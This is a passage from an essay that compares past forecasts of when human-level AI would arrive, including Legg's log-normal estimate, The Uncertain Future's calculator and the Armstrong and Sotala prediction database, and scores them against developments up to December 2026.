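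He thought the cortex was much harder to understand, and did not expect neuroscientists to help much with it for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning researchers would find a substitute for it within ten years. His candidates included deep belief networks, an early type of many-layered neural network that can generate data similar to its training examples. He had also read that graphics cards made such networks learn about 100 times faster. In the following decade, researchers did build very powerful generative networks, though of a different design, and trained them on graphics chips. His reasoning has therefore held up better than that of most forecasters of the time.

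In the comments, Carl Shulman, who writes about the future of AI, questioned the 90 percent range. He argued that equally clever people who knew as much about AI and the brain had very different expectations, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. He gave the example of Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, who strongly disagreed with the estimate. Legg answered that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that those he had asked mostly agreed with him, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

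Shulman had a point, because Legg's own numbers were less settled than they looked. Legg later described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, which rises to a peak and then has a long tail of late dates. Two numbers, μ and σ, determine its shape. If it starts in 2010, the peak comes after 15 years and the mean is 18 years, so

e^(μ − σ²) = 15 and e^(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second equation by the first gives e^(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ is about 0.35. The median, e^μ, is then about 17 years, which puts the halfway point around 2027. This distribution gives human-level AI less than a 4 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2018 and more than a 99 percent chance by 2050. In 2011, Legg gave 10 percent for 2018 and 90 percent for 2050, and in December he wrote that his prediction was unchanged. He seems to have been much surer about the middle of the range than about the ends.

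That December Legg also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, almost all of it learned, that could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate systems could do most of these things, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind's Gato came close to what he had described in 2022, about two and a half years late. It was a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not handle sound.

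Legg told TIME in 2023 that he first made his prediction after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which Kurzweil named 2029. Their agreement is therefore weaker support for a date in the late 2020s than two independent predictions would be.

In 2009 Legg also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had. He has since given a definition that could help settle that argument. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that minimal AGI must handle the cognitive tasks most people can typically do. Full AGI would cover everything the human mind can achieve, including creating new scientific theories and composing symphonies. To qualify as minimal AGI, a system would have to pass tests of all the typical tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to search for months without finding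 a weak point.

This test is demanding because a system fails if there is even one ordinary task that most people can do and it cannot. AI can now prove theorems beyond the best mathematicians, but that does not offset such a failure. No developer appears to have published the result of a search for such a task by December 2026, so the forecast is open.

The outcome at the end of 2028 will not show much about Legg's skill, because a 50 percent forecast gets a Brier penalty of 0.25 whatever happens. His 90 percent range of 2018 to 2036 is a better test. If he put equal chances on either side of it, he saw only a 5 percent chance of arrival after 2036.

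### How The Uncertain Future calculated a date

Legg estimated his distribution as a whole. The Singularity Institute, which had once aimed at 2010, instead used its 2009 website, The Uncertain Future, to ask visitors about the separate developments that human-level AI might require. The site combined their answers to calculate a probability for every year.

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe two routes to AI. Researchers could copy the brain in software without fully understanding it, given fast enough computers and enough knowledge of the brain. Or they could design an AI from a theory of intelligence. Visitors to the site also estimated whether human-level AI was possible on non-biological computers, how long Moore's law would last and how likely a disaster was to set civilisation back. One question was about selecting embryos for desirable genes over several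 generations, presumably because more intelligent people could do research faster.

In simplified form, the calculation for a single year works as follows. Suppose a visitor's answers for 2040 are these:

- a 90 percent chance that human-level AI is possible;
- an 80 percent chance that computers are fast enough to copy a brain;
- a 50 percent chance that scientists know enough about the brain;
- a 30 percent chance that someone has designed an AI from theory;
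- a 90 percent chance that no disaster has stopped the work.

Copying the brain needs both computers and knowledge, so its chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.6 × 0.7), or 58 percent. Multiplying by 0.9 for possibility and 0.9 for the absence of disaster leaves 47 percent. Repeating this for each year gives a curve of how the probability rises.

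For most questions, visitors gave a best guess and a measure of their uncertainty instead of a separate figure for every year, and the site turned these into a log-normal distribution. It counted dates from 1950, so a best guess of 2040 was 90 years. An uncertainty of a factor of 1.2 in either direction gave a range of 75 to 108 years, or 2025 to 2058. The range extends further after the best guess than before it, which suits technologies that can be delayed almost indefinitely.

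This method is useful mainly because it helps people find out why they disagree. Two visitors who get 2030 and 2080 may discover that they differ only about how much of the brain's detail an AI has to copy, and can then argue about that. A visitor whose calculated date is far from their first impression also learns that the date, the impression or both must be wrong.

The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent, but the site acknowledged that they are not. For example, an AI that has to copy individual neurons will need both very fast computers and very detailed brain scans, while a coarser copy would make both requirements easier to meet. If each requirement has a 50 percent chance of being met by 2040 and the two are independent, the chance that both are met is 25 percent. If both depend entirely on the same unknown fact, the chance is 50 percent. The error can therefore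 be large even when every answer is sensible.

The authors also warned visitors that people are usually overconfident and tend to stay too close to any number they have just seen, including the site's default answers. They recommended wider distributions, and suggested answering the questions again another day and averaging the results. They considered it a small mistake to give a 5 percent chance to something whose real chance is one in a million, but a serious mistake to do the reverse.

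The Uncertain Future gave no date of its own, so only its visitors' forecasts can be right or wrong. But its questions hardly covered the approach that has brought AI furthest. Developers trained large networks on enormous amounts of text and found out afterwards what the networks could do, without copying the brain or starting from a theory of intelligence. By the site's definitions this counts as the second route, because it does not copy the brain's architecture, but estimating when somebody would find a good theory of intelligence is different from estimating when this approach would work.

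## What the forecasts had in common and which methods did best

The table groups the main forecasts by the method that contributed most to each date. Several forecasters mixed methods, so some placements are debatable. The table leaves out Kurzweil's many smaller predictions for 2009 and 2019.

| Method | Forecaster and year | Event | Predicted date | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
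| Hardware trends | Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open; met on a loose reading |
| | Yudkowsky, 1996 | Singularity | 2021 | Missed |
| | Bostrom, 1997 | Supercomputers at 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second | 2004–2008 and 2015–2024 | Both met |
| | Bostrom, 1997 | Superintelligence | By 2033 (under 50 percent) | Open |
| | Moravec, 1998 | Supercomputer at 10^14 | By about 2008 | Met |
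| | Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 computer at 10^14 | 2020s | Met for speed, open for memory |
| | Moravec, 1999 | Robots like a lizard and a mouse | 2010 and 2020 | Both missed |
| | Moravec, 1999 | Robots like a monkey and a person | 2030 and 2040 | Both open |
| | Kurzweil, 1999 | Machine passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open |
| | Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2029 | Open |
| | Kurzweil, 2005 | Supercomputer at 10^16 | About 2010 | Came in late 2011 |
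| | Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 computer at 10^16 | 2020 to 2023 | Missed |
| | Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity | 2045 | Open, partly unscorable |
| | Legg, 2009 | Supercomputer at 10^18 | 2020 | Missed by two years |
| Plan for one's own project | Yudkowsky, 2000 | Seed AI | 2010 (target) | Missed |
| | Singularity Institute, 2001 | Seed AI passes human level | 2005 to 2020 | Missed |
| | Goertzel, 2006 | Singularity, "if we really try" | 2016 | Missed as a date; unscorable as a conditional |
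| Fitted historical curve | Schmidhuber, 2006 | Omega | 2040 | Open, almost unscorable |
| Judgement | Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| | Yudkowsky, 2000 | AI, without extra effort | 2020 | Missed |
| | Yudkowsky, 2000 | Nanotechnology | 2002 to 2020 (95 percent) | Missed |
| | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Singularity | Before 2025 | Missed |
| | Legg, 2009 | Human-level AI | 2018 to 2036 (90 percent) | Open |
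| | Legg, 2011 | Proto-AGI | By 2019 | Missed by over two years |
| | AGI-09 survey, 2009 | Machine passes the Turing test | 2040 (median) | Open |

No AI or robot in the table arrived by a deadline that has already passed. The forecasts of computing speed did much better.

### Comparing the methods

Extrapolating past trends worked well for predicting hardware prices. Grace (2015), a researcher at AI Impacts, compared that year's prices with Moravec's graph from 1997. A billion arithmetic operations per second cost about $3, while extending the graph's line gave about $1. After 18 years, the extrapolation was off by a factor of three, or about a year and a half of progress at the fastest rate Moravec had observed. Kurzweil's forecast for a $1,000 computer was less accurate because he assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

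To predict when AI would arrive, forecasters also had to estimate how long the software would take, and their estimates differed widely. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientist David Waltz predicted in 1988 that hardware would reach the human level in 2017 and that AI might take another twenty years. Others thought the software would be ready almost as soon as the hardware.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, explain why the arrival of AI is so hard to predict. They distinguish "grind", which takes hard work and money, from "insight", which takes a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late, but rarely absurdly late. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians seldom try to say when anyone will solve a problem like that. A forecaster who expects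 AI when computers reach a certain speed is treating AI as pure grind, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that such forecasters often don't argue why AI would need no new insights.

The plans depended most on insight and did worst. Yudkowsky and Goertzel both thought they already had most of the necessary ideas. So did Peter Voss, who ran a small AI company and is on AI Impacts' list. In 2007 he said human-level AI was less than ten years away, and probably less than five, because other researchers were taking needlessly difficult routes. Armstrong and Sotala mention research showing that people estimate the length of projects quite well if they are not working on the projects themselves, but all three men were working on theirs.

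The distinction between grind and insight is less sharp than it looked in 2012. Claude, a general-purpose system that Anthropic had improved through years of steady engineering, helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so developers can apparently build machines that supply some of the insight if they put in enough grind.

Fitting curves to historical data is the weakest method. In 1993 Dani Eder, a contributor to an internet newsgroup, predicted 2035 partly because past population growth followed a curve that becomes infinite around that year. But the world's population growth rate had peaked in the 1960s, so the curve had stopped fitting long before he used it. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a blog post from 2026, fits a similar curve to several measures of AI progress and gets a date in 2034. The measures of what AI can do and what it costs all follow straight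 lines. Only the number of research papers about "emergence", the sudden appearance of new abilities, curves towards infinity, and the post concludes that this measures human attention.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such a pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law would probably still hold after most changes that kept a market economy and avoided a major catastrophe. But if steam power had come a century later, Schmidhuber's intervals would no longer halve, and he gives no reason why it couldn't have come that late.

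Forecasts based on judgement had the widest range of dates. In his 2008 blog post *The Singularity Is Far*, Scott Aaronson guessed that human-level AI would take "many more centuries or millennia", though he allowed for surprises. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, but that this was no reason to think it was far off. He argued that when heavier-than-air flight was five years away, it "still looked fifty years off or impossible". Aaronson doubted that this was typical, because physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood what an atomic bomb would require.

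Given the AI of 2026, Aaronson's guess looks much too late, and Legg's forecast looks better. Legg combined judgement with a hardware trend and a close reading of neuroscience. He also gave a range with odds, which makes his forecast much easier to score than most of the others.

Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts tend to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and people who forecast AI decades ahead don't get that quick feedback. Some forecasters now revise their dates every few months. One of them explains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* why his median date for AGI went from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031, then 2033, then 2035 by November 2025. Frequent revision makes the reasoning easier to check, but the dates have not yet settled.

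### Sound methods or later deadlines

Most of the open AI forecasts are in the hardware group, but so are most of the late deadlines. Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil allowed between 30 and 41 years for their final dates, whereas the plans in the table allowed between 10 and 19. Few people plan a project forty years ahead, so it is hard to tell whether the hardware forecasts are still open because their method is sound or because they allowed more time.

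Short forecasts fail first even if every forecaster uses the same method. In a simplified version of an imaginary example from AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, three people in 1980 predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years, three more do the same in 1990, and another three in 2000. If there is no AI by the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. A reader might wrongly conclude from this that the thirty-year forecasters knew more.

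Comparing forecasts with similar deadlines is fairer. Moravec's lizard-level robot and Yudkowsky's seed AI were both due in 2010, and neither arrived. The deadlines for Moravec's mouse-level robot, the Singularity Institute's range and Yudkowsky's 1996 hardware calculation all passed in 2020 or 2021, and none was met. Older hardware forecasts failed too. In 1978 Moravec projected that computers equal to a brain would be cheap within ten years, and that thinking machines would begin to appear then if software kept pace.

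The hardware method has therefore predicted computing power well but has had no successes yet in predicting AI. Its AI forecasts that are still open look better than the failed plans mainly because their dates are later. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, Kurzweil and Vinge will deserve credit for choosing late enough dates when others did not, but some of their reasons for expecting the software by then will have been wrong.

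### The database of 95 dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a much larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each to a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
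- If the forecaster named a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year.
- For a group of experts, he used the median expert's date.
- If the forecaster dated only a lesser AI or a superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36 percent, were for 16 to 25 years after they were made. If the predictions had been spread evenly over 75 years, about 13 percent would have fallen in any ten-year band.

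This seems to support the old joke that AI is always twenty years away, a version of which Platt had made to Vinge. A forecaster who picks such a date can claim to be working on something important without being proved wrong soon. But a constant wait can also be reasonable. Someone who gives AI a 3 percent chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, will always think it has an even chance of arriving within about 23 years. Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg don't fit the joke, because they kept their dates as the years passed. Kurzweil's date of 2029 was 30 years away when he first gave it and is now three years away.

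Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. They counted 21 of 62 expert predictions in the 16-to-25-year band, and 13 of 33 from non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this rested on a misread spreadsheet. The column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained opinion, and did not record whether the person was an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied new figures:

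| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although the numbers in each are small. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that general-AI researchers know more.

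AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, then added some missing predictions, leaving 65. It also questioned the midpoint rule, which treats "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" as dates fifty years apart. Instead, it recorded the latest year for which a statement implied that AI was unlikely and the earliest for which it implied that AI was likely. The medians were 2033 and 2037 respectively, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method.

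Among predictions made since 2000, the median "likely" date was 2033 for general-AI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Neither year has come, but progress by December 2026 makes 2033 look more realistic, so the general-AI researchers may have been closer to the truth even if their enthusiasm biased them.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 failed predictions looked much like all the others, and suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. AI Impacts rejected this inference because failed predictions are disproportionately those with short time horizons. It did find that predictions made before and after 2000 had similar time horizons, which is some evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events.

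### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Some also suspect that forecasters choose dates they hope to live to see. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several male colleagues expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. In a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", she compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for all of them. But she did not publish the comparison or keep the data.

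Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, tried to repeat Maes's exercise in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. He named the idea after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope. Kelly's "law" holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall just within the lifetime of the person making them. He collected predicted dates for the singularity and found that about half fell within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming everyone lived to 100.

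That is weak support, because half is not "most", and any date in the next 73 years would count for a 27-year-old forecaster who is assumed to live to 100. Kelly's version is also much looser than Maes's, in which the dates matched a particular birthday.

Some of Kelly's dates were also wrong or misleading. He listed 2005 for Yudkowsky, who had called that year a preferable target and later gave a range of 2005 to 2020. He listed 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his expectations over much of the century. Kelly may have taken that date from Bostrom's 1997 paper, which gives 2004 as the earliest year in which a supercomputer might reach the lower estimate of the brain's speed. He listed 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also given a range of 5 to 500 years.

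Armstrong and Sotala tested whether forecasters tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, using 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of them, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. In its own version of the data, AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If people placed AI at the end of their lives, the correlation would be strongly negative, since a 30-year-old would predict a wait of about 50 years and a 70-year-old would predict about 10.

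The forecasters in the table fit Kelly's loose version but not Maes's strict one. Vinge would have been 86 at the end of his window, Moravec will be 92 at the end of 2040, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. But Yudkowsky was 31 in 2010, and Goertzel turned 50 in 2016. Kurzweil has openly hoped to survive until the Singularity, and Aaronson mentions that Kurzweil took hundreds of supplements a day to improve his chances. That hope is a motive for optimism, but it cannot explain why Yudkowsky and Goertzel, who are much younger, chose even earlier dates.

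AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. It may still hold for copying minds into computers, which would save the forecaster's life more directly.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Nine people and one survey produced all the forecasts in the table, and they influenced one another. Bostrom used Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and Legg first chose his date after reading Kurzweil. Yudkowsky or his institute made six of the forecasts, so the poor record of forecasts based on plans and judgement is largely his.

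The table also overrepresents people who became famous for bold dates. AI Impacts found that surveys often gave later dates than public statements by similar people, sometimes by a decade or more, probably because people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. The table includes almost no sceptics, and their forecasts are hard to mark as missed. For example, Aaronson's forecast of "centuries" would still be open after 2200 if AI never came.

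The verdict on a vaguely worded forecast can depend on which year is taken as the prediction. For the Singularity Institute's range of 2005 to 2020, Kelly used 2005, Boys Who Cried AI lists 2010, and Armstrong's midpoint rule would give 2012. All three count as misses. The choice matters more for Vinge, whose window is still open. If the midpoint is used, his forecast failed nine years ago, in 2017, a year he never named.

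Judging a forecast in hindsight can also favor the forecaster. Moravec's $1,000 computer is fast enough if we count graphics cards and 8-bit arithmetic, but few people in 1998 would have included either in the terms of a bet.

### What most forecasters failed to foresee

Most of the forecasters did not expect machines to become capable mainly by learning from enormous collections of text. Yudkowsky planned to program a mind by hand, and Bostrom expected researchers to learn from the brain. Kurzweil came closest, since he expected a machine to read all of human literature, though only after scientists had copied the brain's design.

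Moravec concluded in his 1998 paper that learning would matter more as computers grew. He observed that small programs worked best when people wrote them carefully by hand, while larger ones had so many adjustable settings that learning set them better. In the late 1980s, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, but a decade later the best ones learned everything from examples. A speech recogniser called Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. However, Moravec expected the necessary experience to come from robots, and did not suggest that a machine could get so much of it from text.

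Few of the forecasters expected a handful of companies to own most of the computing power used for AI. Vinge imagined huge numbers of small networked devices, and Moravec a cheap computer in every robot. The seed AI in Yudkowsky's *The next 100 months* was to run on donated spare computing capacity.

Moravec again came closest in his 1998 exchange with Hanson, when he suggested that "Microsoft or someone else" might give its researchers much more computing power. Microsoft later put billions of dollars into OpenAI. But Moravec thought the added computing power would speed up the work only "somewhat", and he expected decisions about AI research to become more widely distributed.

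The forecasters also tended to write as if AI would arrive at one moment, but for a long time machines have been far better than people at some things and worse at others. Hanson expected gradual change, and Vinge later allowed for it. In 2008, Aaronson aptly compared AI to cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys" instead of one, but he wrongly assumed that so many keys would take centuries to find. He also proposed proving the Riemann hypothesis in a second or less as a sign of superhuman intelligence. AI has now proved it, but took longer than that.

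Moravec's 1998 paper has the best picture of this uneven progress. He imagined human abilities as a landscape and computing power as a slowly rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory were lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were foothills the water had just reached. Movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the highest peaks.

This order fits the AI of 2026 better than Moravec's own schedule for robots does, because machines have matched people at proving theorems but not at housework. He ranked social interaction as too difficult, however, since language models can already pass for people in short conversations. In this picture, no single year marks the arrival of AI. Moravec expected machines to match people at even the hardest tasks within half a century, or by about 2048.
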